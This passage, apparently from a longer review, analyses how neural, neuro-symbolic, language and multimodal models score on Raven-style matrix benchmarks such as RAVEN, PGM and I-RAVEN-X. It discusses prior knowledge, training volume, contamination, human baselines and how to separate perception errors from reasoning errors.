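The network learned something about the rules from the answers, and much of what it learned carried over to new shapes. But its accuracy fell as the number of rules grew, and every RAVEN puzzle has at least four rules. It also needs a fixed number of objects, whereas the number varies in RAVEN's grid layouts.

Even this network has some prior knowledge, because its wiring makes it compare like with like. When the researchers let it learn the wiring instead, its accuracy on a simpler task, matching pairs of objects that share a relation, fell from 88.5% to 65.9%.

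### The argument from supplied rules

The case against treating NVSA's score as a measure of reasoning runs as follows:

1. Raven's test is mainly a test of how well people work out what sort of pattern to look for.
2. NVSA has a complete list of the patterns before it attempts a puzzle.
3. It therefore only has to recognise the attributes, select a rule for each and apply it.
4. Its success is evidence that it can do these things, but not that it can discover rules.

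The first premise fits the way examiners give the test, since they never explain why an answer is correct. The second is true by design. For the size attribute, the list has about eight rules: constant, distribute three, addition, subtraction, and increases or decreases of one or two steps. The conclusion seems right, but it weakens the comparison between NVSA and people more than it weakens its designers' main claims, which concern perception and search speed.

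The second premise still partly applies to the system that learns formulas, because it discovers its rules during training and its list is fixed by the time of the test. The same is true of an ordinary network trained on thousands of examples of each rule. It may have discovered those rules, but its test score does not show that it can discover a new one.

Defenders of these solvers can reply that people also bring familiar concepts to the test, so if prior concepts disqualified a solver, they would disqualify people too. Someone who notices that the squares grow along each row already had the idea of growth. Some tests for AI openly assume such knowledge. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a solver infers a rule from a few example grids, as built around humanlike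 "core-knowledge" priors.

This reply shows that a solver may start with concepts, but not that NVSA starts the way a person does. People have to find the few concepts that matter among the vast number they know, while everything on NVSA's list is relevant. In Lösche's first experiment, a short lesson on the rules raised pupils' scores, although they presumably already knew what it means for something to grow or be added. This suggests that the difference has some effect.

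The taught pupils still failed more than half of the puzzles, so selecting and applying rules must be difficult for people even when they know the rules. Working memory is probably part of the difficulty. Yang and Kunda report that researchers use it to explain why puzzles with more objects and rules are harder. NVSA still has to select and apply rules, but these steps need not be hard for a machine for the same reasons, because a computer can store intermediate results without losing track of them.

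*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* examines the rules that AI models and people give for ARC-style puzzles, and finds that performance can overestimate competence. Asking a solver to state its rule can expose a network that reaches right answers by a shortcut, but it does not show whether the solver discovered the rule itself. NVSA would pass this check easily, because its chosen rule is open to inspection, even though its designers wrote that rule.

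### The argument from practice

Practice also makes a score weaker evidence of how well someone copes with novelty, and networks train on far more puzzles than any test-taker could. At one minute per puzzle, PGM's 1.2 million training puzzles would take a person 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. Networks also go through a training set repeatedly. NVSA trained on the 6,000 puzzles for each layout 150 times, or 900,000 attempts per layout.

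People have practised too, though not on matrix puzzles. They have spent years looking at shapes, counting things and comparing sizes, whereas many networks start from random numbers and must learn even what a triangle looks like from the puzzles. Some evidence suggests that much of the training goes into perception. When Hersche and colleagues supplied the attribute values, one pass through the training set worked nearly as well as fifty. The logic network, whose vision module had been trained separately, needed only 5,000 puzzles to learn one rule fairly well. However, both systems also have built-in structure that makes rules easier to learn, so these results do not show how much of the training is needed for learning to see and how much for learning to reason.

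The objection is weaker for transfer. Barrett and colleagues point out that PGM's training puzzles resemble its test puzzles much more than everyday life resembles a matrix puzzle, yet WReN failed when a familiar rule governed a new attribute. Yang and Kunda likewise argue that training on a large dataset prepares a model for a very limited part of the problem domain, whereas people can do well across all of it after a few examples or none. The number of training puzzles therefore matters less than how widely the resulting skill applies, which an in-distribution score does not measure.

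### How people score on RAVEN and PGM

RAVEN's designers reported that human participants averaged 84.4%. The table compares people's scores on each layout with those of the solvers described above. The human scores are for the original RAVEN, and the solvers' scores are for I-RAVEN, which has the same grids.

| Layout | People | NVSA | NVSA trained on true attributes | Learned formulas, given true attributes |
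|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 95.5 | 99.8 | 100 | 99.1 |
| 2x2Grid | 81.8 | 96.2 | 99.5 | 73.5 |
| 3x3Grid | 79.6 | 54.3 | 97.1 | 50.9 |
| Left-Right | 86.4 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Up-Down | 81.8 | 99.9 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Out-InCenter | 86.4 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Out-InGrid | 81.8 | 67.1 | 96.4 | 65.2 |
| **Average** | **84.4** | **88.1** | **99.0** | **84.1** |

NVSA's average is slightly higher than the human average, but its scores vary much more across the layouts, with a range of 46 points compared with 16 for people. It is nearly perfect on five layouts and well below people on the two most crowded ones. The system that learns formulas has almost exactly the human average and an even wider range than NVSA. These systems' errors evidently have different causes from people's errors.

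The human average may also be imprecise. Allowing for rounding, all seven layout scores are multiples of 1/44, which suggests that each is based on a few dozen answers. With 44 answers per layout, the sampling error of the average would be about two points, and more if some participants were much better than others. NVSA's lead of three or four points would then be too small to show that it is more accurate than people in general.

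Barrett and colleagues gave no human baseline for PGM because they thought it would be "misleading". They explained that people come to such tests with no prior experience, while their models had trained on puzzles carefully matched to the test. They also considered it highly unlikely that the models reached their answers the way successful people do.

"Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks" describes some informal testing of people, without saying how many took part. Those with a lot of experience of such tests could score above 80%, while newcomers "would often fail to answer all the questions". The 80% figure is higher than WReN's 62.6% and lower than the 99% that later networks reached, but it is a poor benchmark for networks. The people may have had the simplified sample puzzles, with fewer sizes and shades, and they certainly had far less practice than the networks.

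### Whether the puzzles measure fluid intelligence

According to Yang and Kunda, newcomers to PGM failed almost all the puzzles, while experienced participants scored above 80%. They see this as a warning that the puzzles may measure crystallised rather than fluid intelligence, a distinction drawn by the psychologist Raymond Cattell. Fluid intelligence is the ability to perceive complex relations when memory holds no ready answer, and crystallised intelligence consists of habits of judgement already established in a particular field. These are close to Raven's eductive and reproductive abilities. A test of fluid intelligence should not depend heavily on experience with the test, so Yang and Kunda would expect such a gap from a test of crystallised intelligence.

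This goes further than the PGM paper's account of the informal test supports. "Fail to answer all the questions" could mean that newcomers got none right, or only that they missed some, which would be unsurprising on a hard test. The experienced participants may also have been better at such puzzles to begin with. The result is enough reason to doubt that PGM measures fluid intelligence in people, but it is not strong evidence of what the dataset does measure.

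Yang and Kunda also raise more general objections that do not depend on this result. Raven's matrices count as a measure of general intelligence because people's scores on them correlate with their scores on other mental tests. A network that solves matrix puzzles usually can't attempt those other tests, so nothing links its score to a general ability. PGM and RAVEN also repeat a few rules and arrangements across a huge number of puzzles, whereas a good human test is short, varied and evenly graded in difficulty.

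Researchers could test the generated puzzles on people more thoroughly. Wang and Su compared error rates on their own puzzles and on Raven's. Yang and Kunda describe a similar comparison for the Sandia Matrix Generation Software, whose puzzles proved about as hard as Raven's for the same group of college students. Such a comparison for PGM or RAVEN could show whether their puzzles work as an intelligence test for people, but it would not show that a high score means the same thing for a trained network.

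Yang and Kunda suggest treating each learning task, rather than each puzzle, as the counterpart of an item on a human test. A learning task includes both what a model trains on and what it must then solve, and PGM's splits are among their examples. A split is harder when the concepts in training are further from those in the test, so splits could be ordered from easy to hard, as Raven's puzzles are, to form a scale of learning ability. The neutral split would be one of the easy items. But researchers would first have to agree on how much prior knowledge a model may start with, because a designer can make a hard split easy by building in the generalisation it tests.

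## Language and multimodal models on RAVEN-style puzzles

Researchers trained almost all the solvers described so far on matrix puzzles before testing them. A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, learns mainly by predicting text from the web and other sources, and a multimodal model also accepts images. Researchers usually give such a model a puzzle with brief instructions and no practice, which they call zero-shot testing. This is much closer to how a person takes Raven's test, and it seems to answer the objection that networks are trained on thousands of puzzles from the same generator as the test. However, outsiders can rarely check whether a model's training data included such puzzles.

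### Puzzles in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test material in training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways it can happen. When developers collect training data from the web, they may include a benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. They may also add similar questions later in training, or deliberately include the benchmark to raise a score. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that contamination is hardest to assess in closed models, whose developers do not disclose the training data. Researchers can test whether a model predicts the benchmark's text unusually well, but this is often a weak sign of contamination in modern models.

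RAVEN's generator is public, so a developer could train a model on millions of new RAVEN puzzles without using any from the test set. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) warns that training on material with the same structure as a test can compromise the score, and that the usual search for matching runs of words does not detect such material.

Held-out splits are of little use for testing language and multimodal models. PGM's designers made the whole training set, so they could withhold every rule on the colour of shapes, but nobody can remove every row of darkening shapes from the web data these models are trained on. Researchers can only write new puzzles, or change old ones so much that a memorised pattern is unlikely to fit.

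### Turning a puzzle into text

Many tests use text, either because the model cannot process images or because the researchers want to study reasoning alone. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *I-RAVEN-X*, give this text version of a Center puzzle from I-RAVEN, the version of RAVEN with repaired answer panels:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | (3, 5, 5) | (6, 5, 5) | (4, 5, 5) |
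| **Middle** | (4, 3, 1) | (3, 3, 1) | (6, 3, 1) |
| **Bottom** | (6, 1, 7) | (4, 1, 7) | *Missing* |

Each panel is written as three numbers, for shape, size and colour. The first number takes the values 3, 4 and 6 in every row, so the missing panel's first number is 3. The other two numbers stay the same along each row, so the answer is (3, 1, 7).

Someone working from the image would have to find the shape in each panel, identify it, judge its size and shade, and work out that its rotation is irrelevant. In the text version, all of this is already done, so the solver only has to find the rules and apply them.

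Hu, Storks and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Analogical Reasoning with Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested GPT-3 on text versions of all seven layouts. They did not ask the model for an answer. They completed the puzzle's text with each answer panel *y* in turn and calculated

score(*y*) = (1/*n*) log *P*(text completed with *y*)

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to the text and *n* is its length in tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. The answer with the highest score counted as the model's choice.

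Scores depended heavily on how the researchers encoded the puzzles as text. On Center puzzles, GPT-3 scored 77.2% when numbers stood for the attributes. The best score was 51.8% when random words replaced the numbers, which hid the order of the sizes and shades, and 28.2% when the researchers drew each shape as a block of typed characters.

They also tried splitting each puzzle into a separate prompt for each attribute and each part of the panel, then adding up the scores.

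| Layout | Bottom row only | Whole puzzle | Whole puzzle, split prompts | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 36.8 | 77.2 | 80.0 | 95.6 |
| 2x2Grid | 54.0 | 78.0 | 87.8 | 81.8 |
| 3x3Grid | 73.0 | 86.4 | 93.2 | 79.6 |
| Left-Right | 14.0 | 54.2 | 77.6 | 86.4 |
| Up-Down | 12.4 | 53.6 | 78.0 | 81.8 |
| Out-InCenter | 19.6 | 64.8 | 82.8 | 86.4 |
| Out-InGrid | 32.0 | 74.8 | 92.6 | 81.8 |

With split prompts, GPT-3 averaged 84.6%, almost exactly the human average. But splitting the puzzle reveals that the attributes follow separate rules, which a person has to discover. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this arguably does part of the reasoning. For grids, the conversion to text also counts the objects and lists the occupied slots, whereas the human participants worked from images, after some training on the task.

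The first column of scores is harder to explain. Without the top two rows, the solver has almost no evidence of the rules, yet GPT-3 scored 73.0% on 3x3Grid. RAVEN's flawed answer panels are probably not the reason, because the method scores each answer separately and the researchers got comparable results on I-RAVEN. Continuing a pattern from the two remaining panels, such as a constant shade, doesn't seem to explain the score either, because that should help much more with some rules than with others, and the differences between rules were small. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model has a useful prior expectation about such sequences, and they question how objective a test RAVEN is.

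Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reduced the risk of contamination by writing new puzzles, the Digit Matrices, which use digits instead of shapes and rules modelled on those in Raven's standard test. A later version of GPT-3 did better on average than 40 university students, both when it wrote the answer and when it chose from a list, though the best student got everything right. The students made about as many errors with digits as other people had made with Raven's original images, presumably because people recognise the shapes easily.

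### Rows of ten and a thousand values

I-RAVEN-X, published in October 2025, is a harder text version of I-RAVEN's Center layout. Each row has ten panels instead of three, and each attribute can take up to 1,000 values. The same four rules apply to the longer rows. Under the arithmetic rule, for example, an attribute's value in the last panel may be the sum of its values in the other nine.

In one puzzle, the second number in the bottom row falls from 35 to 27 over nine panels, so it must be 26 in the missing panel. The third number is always 52. The first number takes the same ten values in every row, shifted one place from row to row. The only one of these values missing from the bottom row is 7, so the answer is (7, 26, 52).

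Camposampiero and colleagues tested two ordinary language models, GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B, and two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Newer models have since superseded all four.

| Model | I-RAVEN, whole puzzle | I-RAVEN, arithmetic | I-RAVEN-X, whole puzzle | I-RAVEN-X, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 85.0 | 45.0 | 74.2 | 0.4 |
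| GPT-4 | 93.2 | 73.6 | 76.6 | 8.4 |
| o3-mini (medium effort) | 86.6 | 74.4 | 81.0 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6 | 74.8 | 82.8 | 65.8 |

The I-RAVEN-X scores are for attributes with 1,000 possible values. For attributes that follow an arithmetic rule, the arithmetic columns give the percentage each model got right. GPT-4's arithmetic accuracy fell from 73.6% to 8.4%, while o3-mini's fell by about 14 points and R1's by nine. The researchers conclude that reasoning models generalise much better to longer rows and wider ranges of values.

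GPT-4 got only 8.4% of the arithmetic right but solved 76.6% of the puzzles. This is possible because the answer panels offer just two values for each attribute. Shape never follows the arithmetic rule, and size and colour each follow it a quarter of the time. A solver that handles every other rule perfectly and guesses on arithmetic is therefore right with probability 7/8 for size and 7/8 for colour, and solves

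(7/8)² = 49/64 ≈ 76.6%

of the puzzles. GPT-4's score is the same to the first decimal. It evidently coped well with constants, progressions and reordered values even in rows of ten, and failed almost entirely at adding nine numbers. It also had to add them without writing anything down. Its answers came to about 21 tokens per puzzle, spread over 21 prompts, while o3-mini wrote over 7,000 tokens on average.

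The arithmetic scores of GPT-4 and Llama may not be comparable with those of the reasoning models. GPT-4 and Llama apparently had to produce each value themselves, so a guess would almost never be right. The reasoning models chose among the eight answer panels, where a guess gets any one attribute right half the time. In the hardest condition, described below, o3-mini solved only 17.0% of the puzzles but scored 41.1% on arithmetic, which makes sense only if the score includes lucky guesses. If so, o3-mini's 60.8% in the table corresponds to working out about 22% of the values and guessing the rest, and R1's 65.8% to working out about 32%.

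On whole puzzles, where the comparison is fairer, the reasoning models beat GPT-4 by four to six points using one prompt per puzzle. GPT-4 had a separate prompt for each attribute, and the researchers ran each prompt seven times and took a majority vote. When they gave GPT-4 all the attributes together, as they did for the reasoning models, its score on ordinary I-RAVEN fell from 93.2% to 74.8%.

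### Irrelevant attributes and uncertain values

Camposampiero and colleagues also restored two difficulties that converting the puzzles to text removes. To simulate the irrelevant details in an image, they added up to ten extra attributes with random values to every panel. To simulate a vision system's uncertainty about what it detects, they replaced each exact value with three neighbouring values and their probabilities, such as 21% for 916, 53% for 917 and 26% for 918.

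| Condition (I-RAVEN-X, 1,000 values) | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 81.0 | 82.8 |
| Ten irrelevant attributes | 69.8 | 77.0 |
| Uncertain values | 75.6 | 63.0 |
| Both | 17.0 | 23.2 |

Each kind of noise alone lowered the models' accuracy by 5 to 20 points, and together they brought both models close to chance. Earlier, Hu and colleagues had found that adding one irrelevant attribute, the rotation of the shape, lowered GPT-3's accuracy on Center by less than five points, so a single distraction is evidently a mild test.

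The researchers conclude that reasoning models cannot explore several probable outcomes at once, but the puzzles do not require this. The true value always has a probability above 50%, so a solver could recover the original puzzle by keeping only the most probable value of each attribute. The models therefore failed at something more basic than reasoning with probabilities. They either did not find this simplification or could not carry it out reliably over such a long prompt, which could contain over 1,400 values (37 panels with 13 attributes each, and three possible values per attribute).

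Some of o3-mini's collapse may also come from its token limit. In the hardest condition it used about 18,500 tokens on average, out of a maximum of 25,000, and the researchers recorded a fixed default answer whenever they could not find an answer in the output. The limit would not explain R1's collapse, since R1 averaged only about 7,100 tokens.

### RAVEN puzzles as images

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten multimodal models on images of the puzzles. Their benchmark, NeuroCognition, includes 140 puzzles from the original RAVEN, 20 for each layout. For each puzzle, the model receives one picture that contains the grid and all eight answer panels.

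The best model, Qwen3-VL-235B, averaged 49.3% over the seven layouts. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 40.0%, GPT-5 27.9% and Claude Sonnet 4 22.1%. Three others scored at or near chance. The order of the models is uncertain, because each attempted the puzzles only once and the sampling error is about four points for most of them. All the models did clearly worse than people, who score over 80%.

GPT-5 solved only five of the 20 Center puzzles, even though they have just one shape per panel. The earlier OpenAI model o3-mini had scored 86.6% on text versions of Center puzzles. The two tests are not identical, but the large gap suggests that GPT-5 mainly had trouble reading the shapes' attributes from the images.

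These puzzles use RAVEN's original answer panels, which can reveal the right answer without the rest of the puzzle. A model that has not trained on thousands of marked answers is unlikely to use this shortcut, but the researchers did not run a context-blind test, so the shortcut could account for some of the correct answers.

NeuroCognition also has 200 text puzzles, and most models did better on these than on the images. On the multiple-choice version, GPT-5 scored 54.0% and Grok 4 Fast, which had scored 10.0% on the images, scored 69.0%. People did worse on the text. Nine volunteers averaged 43.0%, while the published human score that Haznitrama and colleagues cite for the images is 81.4%. They conclude that the difficulty with images comes from the models and not from the task.

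That conclusion is too strong for this comparison, because the text puzzles use different rules from RAVEN's. Each cell contains a string of characters, and the rules concern such things as the number of vowels or whether the characters are in order. A person may find it hard to notice that the number of capital letters rises by two, but that has little to do with whether the puzzle uses text or images. The Digit Matrices kept closer to the rules of Raven's original problems, and people found them about as hard as those problems.

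The researchers also gave the models hints about which patterns to look for, and the hints made no significant difference. The researchers infer that the models are weak at abstract reasoning itself. But hints would not help a model that misreads the shapes either, so the result on the image puzzles could also be due to poor perception.

Unlike the networks that Yang and Kunda criticised, general-purpose models can attempt many other tests, so researchers can check whether their matrix scores reflect a general ability. Among the ten models, scores on the RAVEN images had almost no correlation (0.09) with average scores on 11 standard AI benchmarks. They correlated strongly (0.87) with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual puzzles, though only six models had scores on it. Both figures are imprecise because there are so few models, but they do not support the idea that the image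 puzzles measure a general ability in AI models as they do in people.

Video generators can also attempt matrix puzzles by producing a clip that ends with the completed grid. Deng (2025), in *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation*, reports that OpenAI's Sora 2 solved 11 of 15 simple puzzles this way. It had no answer panels to choose from, so guessing would have helped very little.

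### Errors of perception and errors of inference

When a model fails on a puzzle given as an image, it may have misread the panels or failed to find the rule. WReN's failure to extrapolate on PGM had the same two possible explanations, but a multimodal model can at least describe the panels, which helps show whether it misread them.

In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used such descriptions on three sets of related puzzles. In Mini-ARC, the solver infers how one coloured grid turns into another. In Bongard-LOGO, it finds what a set of drawings has in common, and in ACRE it works out which objects make a board light up. The researchers had a model describe each image separately so that the descriptions could not reveal a pattern across images. A model then attempted each puzzle using both the images and the descriptions.

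When GPT-4o used its own descriptions of the puzzles, its accuracy rose from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO. On ACRE, the weaker model LLaVA-1.5 rose from 22.0% to 34.5% with its own descriptions, and to 82.5% with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o scored 93.0% on ACRE by itself, so most of the gap between the two models came from perception.

The researchers also read the models' working and attributed about 80% of the failures to perception. This probably overstates perception's share, because they assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong. If a model misread a picture, the failure counted as perceptual even if the model would also have failed at the reasoning. When descriptions reduced the perception errors on Bongard-LOGO, failures to infer the rule rose from 5 to 12 in the same 100 puzzles. On Mini-ARC, GPT-4o still failed about 80% of the time with descriptions.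 The study gives good reason to treat a low score on picture puzzles as weak evidence of poor reasoning, but both models were old by the time it appeared and none of the puzzles came from RAVEN.

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) tested much stronger models on *VRIQ*, a set of 1,391 visual puzzles of five kinds, including matrices. The puzzles are not from RAVEN, and each kind comes in an abstract form with geometric shapes and a natural form with everyday objects. The table gives the scores on matrices.

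| Solver | Abstract matrices | Natural matrices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (medium effort) | 85.1 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high effort) | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.3 | 89.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.1 | 86.3 |
| Average of 17 older or smaller models | 28.9 | 46.0 |
| People | 88.3 | 96.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on abstract matrices, which is within sampling error of the human score, itself based on 60 answers. This suggests that a model working from the image alone can match people on some abstract matrix puzzles. It did much worse than people on other abstract puzzles, such as those about three-dimensional objects, where it scored 50.0% and people scored 85.0%. The researchers adapted some of the abstract puzzles from public examination questions, changing their appearance but keeping the rules, so the model may have benefited from seeing the original questions in training.

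Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked five models to describe each of 209 natural puzzles before solving it, to separate errors of description from errors of inference. Another model, GPT-5.2, compared each description with a human-checked reference, and its verdicts agreed with human verdicts 93% of the time. The last column below is not in the paper but can be calculated from its other figures, because overall accuracy is the average of accuracy after correct descriptions and accuracy after faulty ones, weighted by how often each occurs.

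| Model | Correct descriptions | Accuracy after a correct description | Accuracy after a faulty description |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 12.0 | 52.0 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.2 | 69.2 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 92.3 | 90.7 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7 | 88.1 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6 | 91.1 | 90 |

The researchers stress that even the strongest models got 9% to 12% of the puzzles wrong after describing them correctly, so an accurate description does not guarantee a correct answer. The last column shows that GPT-4o almost always failed after a faulty description, as expected if its descriptions reflected what it had perceived. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did as well after faulty descriptions as after correct ones, so they must often have used details of the image that they left out or reported wrongly. The researchers allow for this and treat the descriptions as a diagnostic sign, not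 a direct measure of perception.

For these two models, then, the written description doesn't reliably show where an error arose. Some failures after a correct description are probably reasoning errors, but a model could also describe a panel correctly and misread it while solving the puzzle.

A more direct test supplies the reference description along with the image. GPT-4o then gained between two and six points on each kind of puzzle, and LLaVA-1.6 gained up to 42. GPT-4o still got 10% to 17% of the puzzles wrong. Because it had the correct description, these mistakes are better evidence of errors in inference. The researchers did not run this test on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. They also supplied descriptions only for everyday objects, so it remains unclear whether Claude Opus 5's 46.1% on abstract matrices, the kind closest to RAVEN, reflects trouble with the shapes or with the rules.
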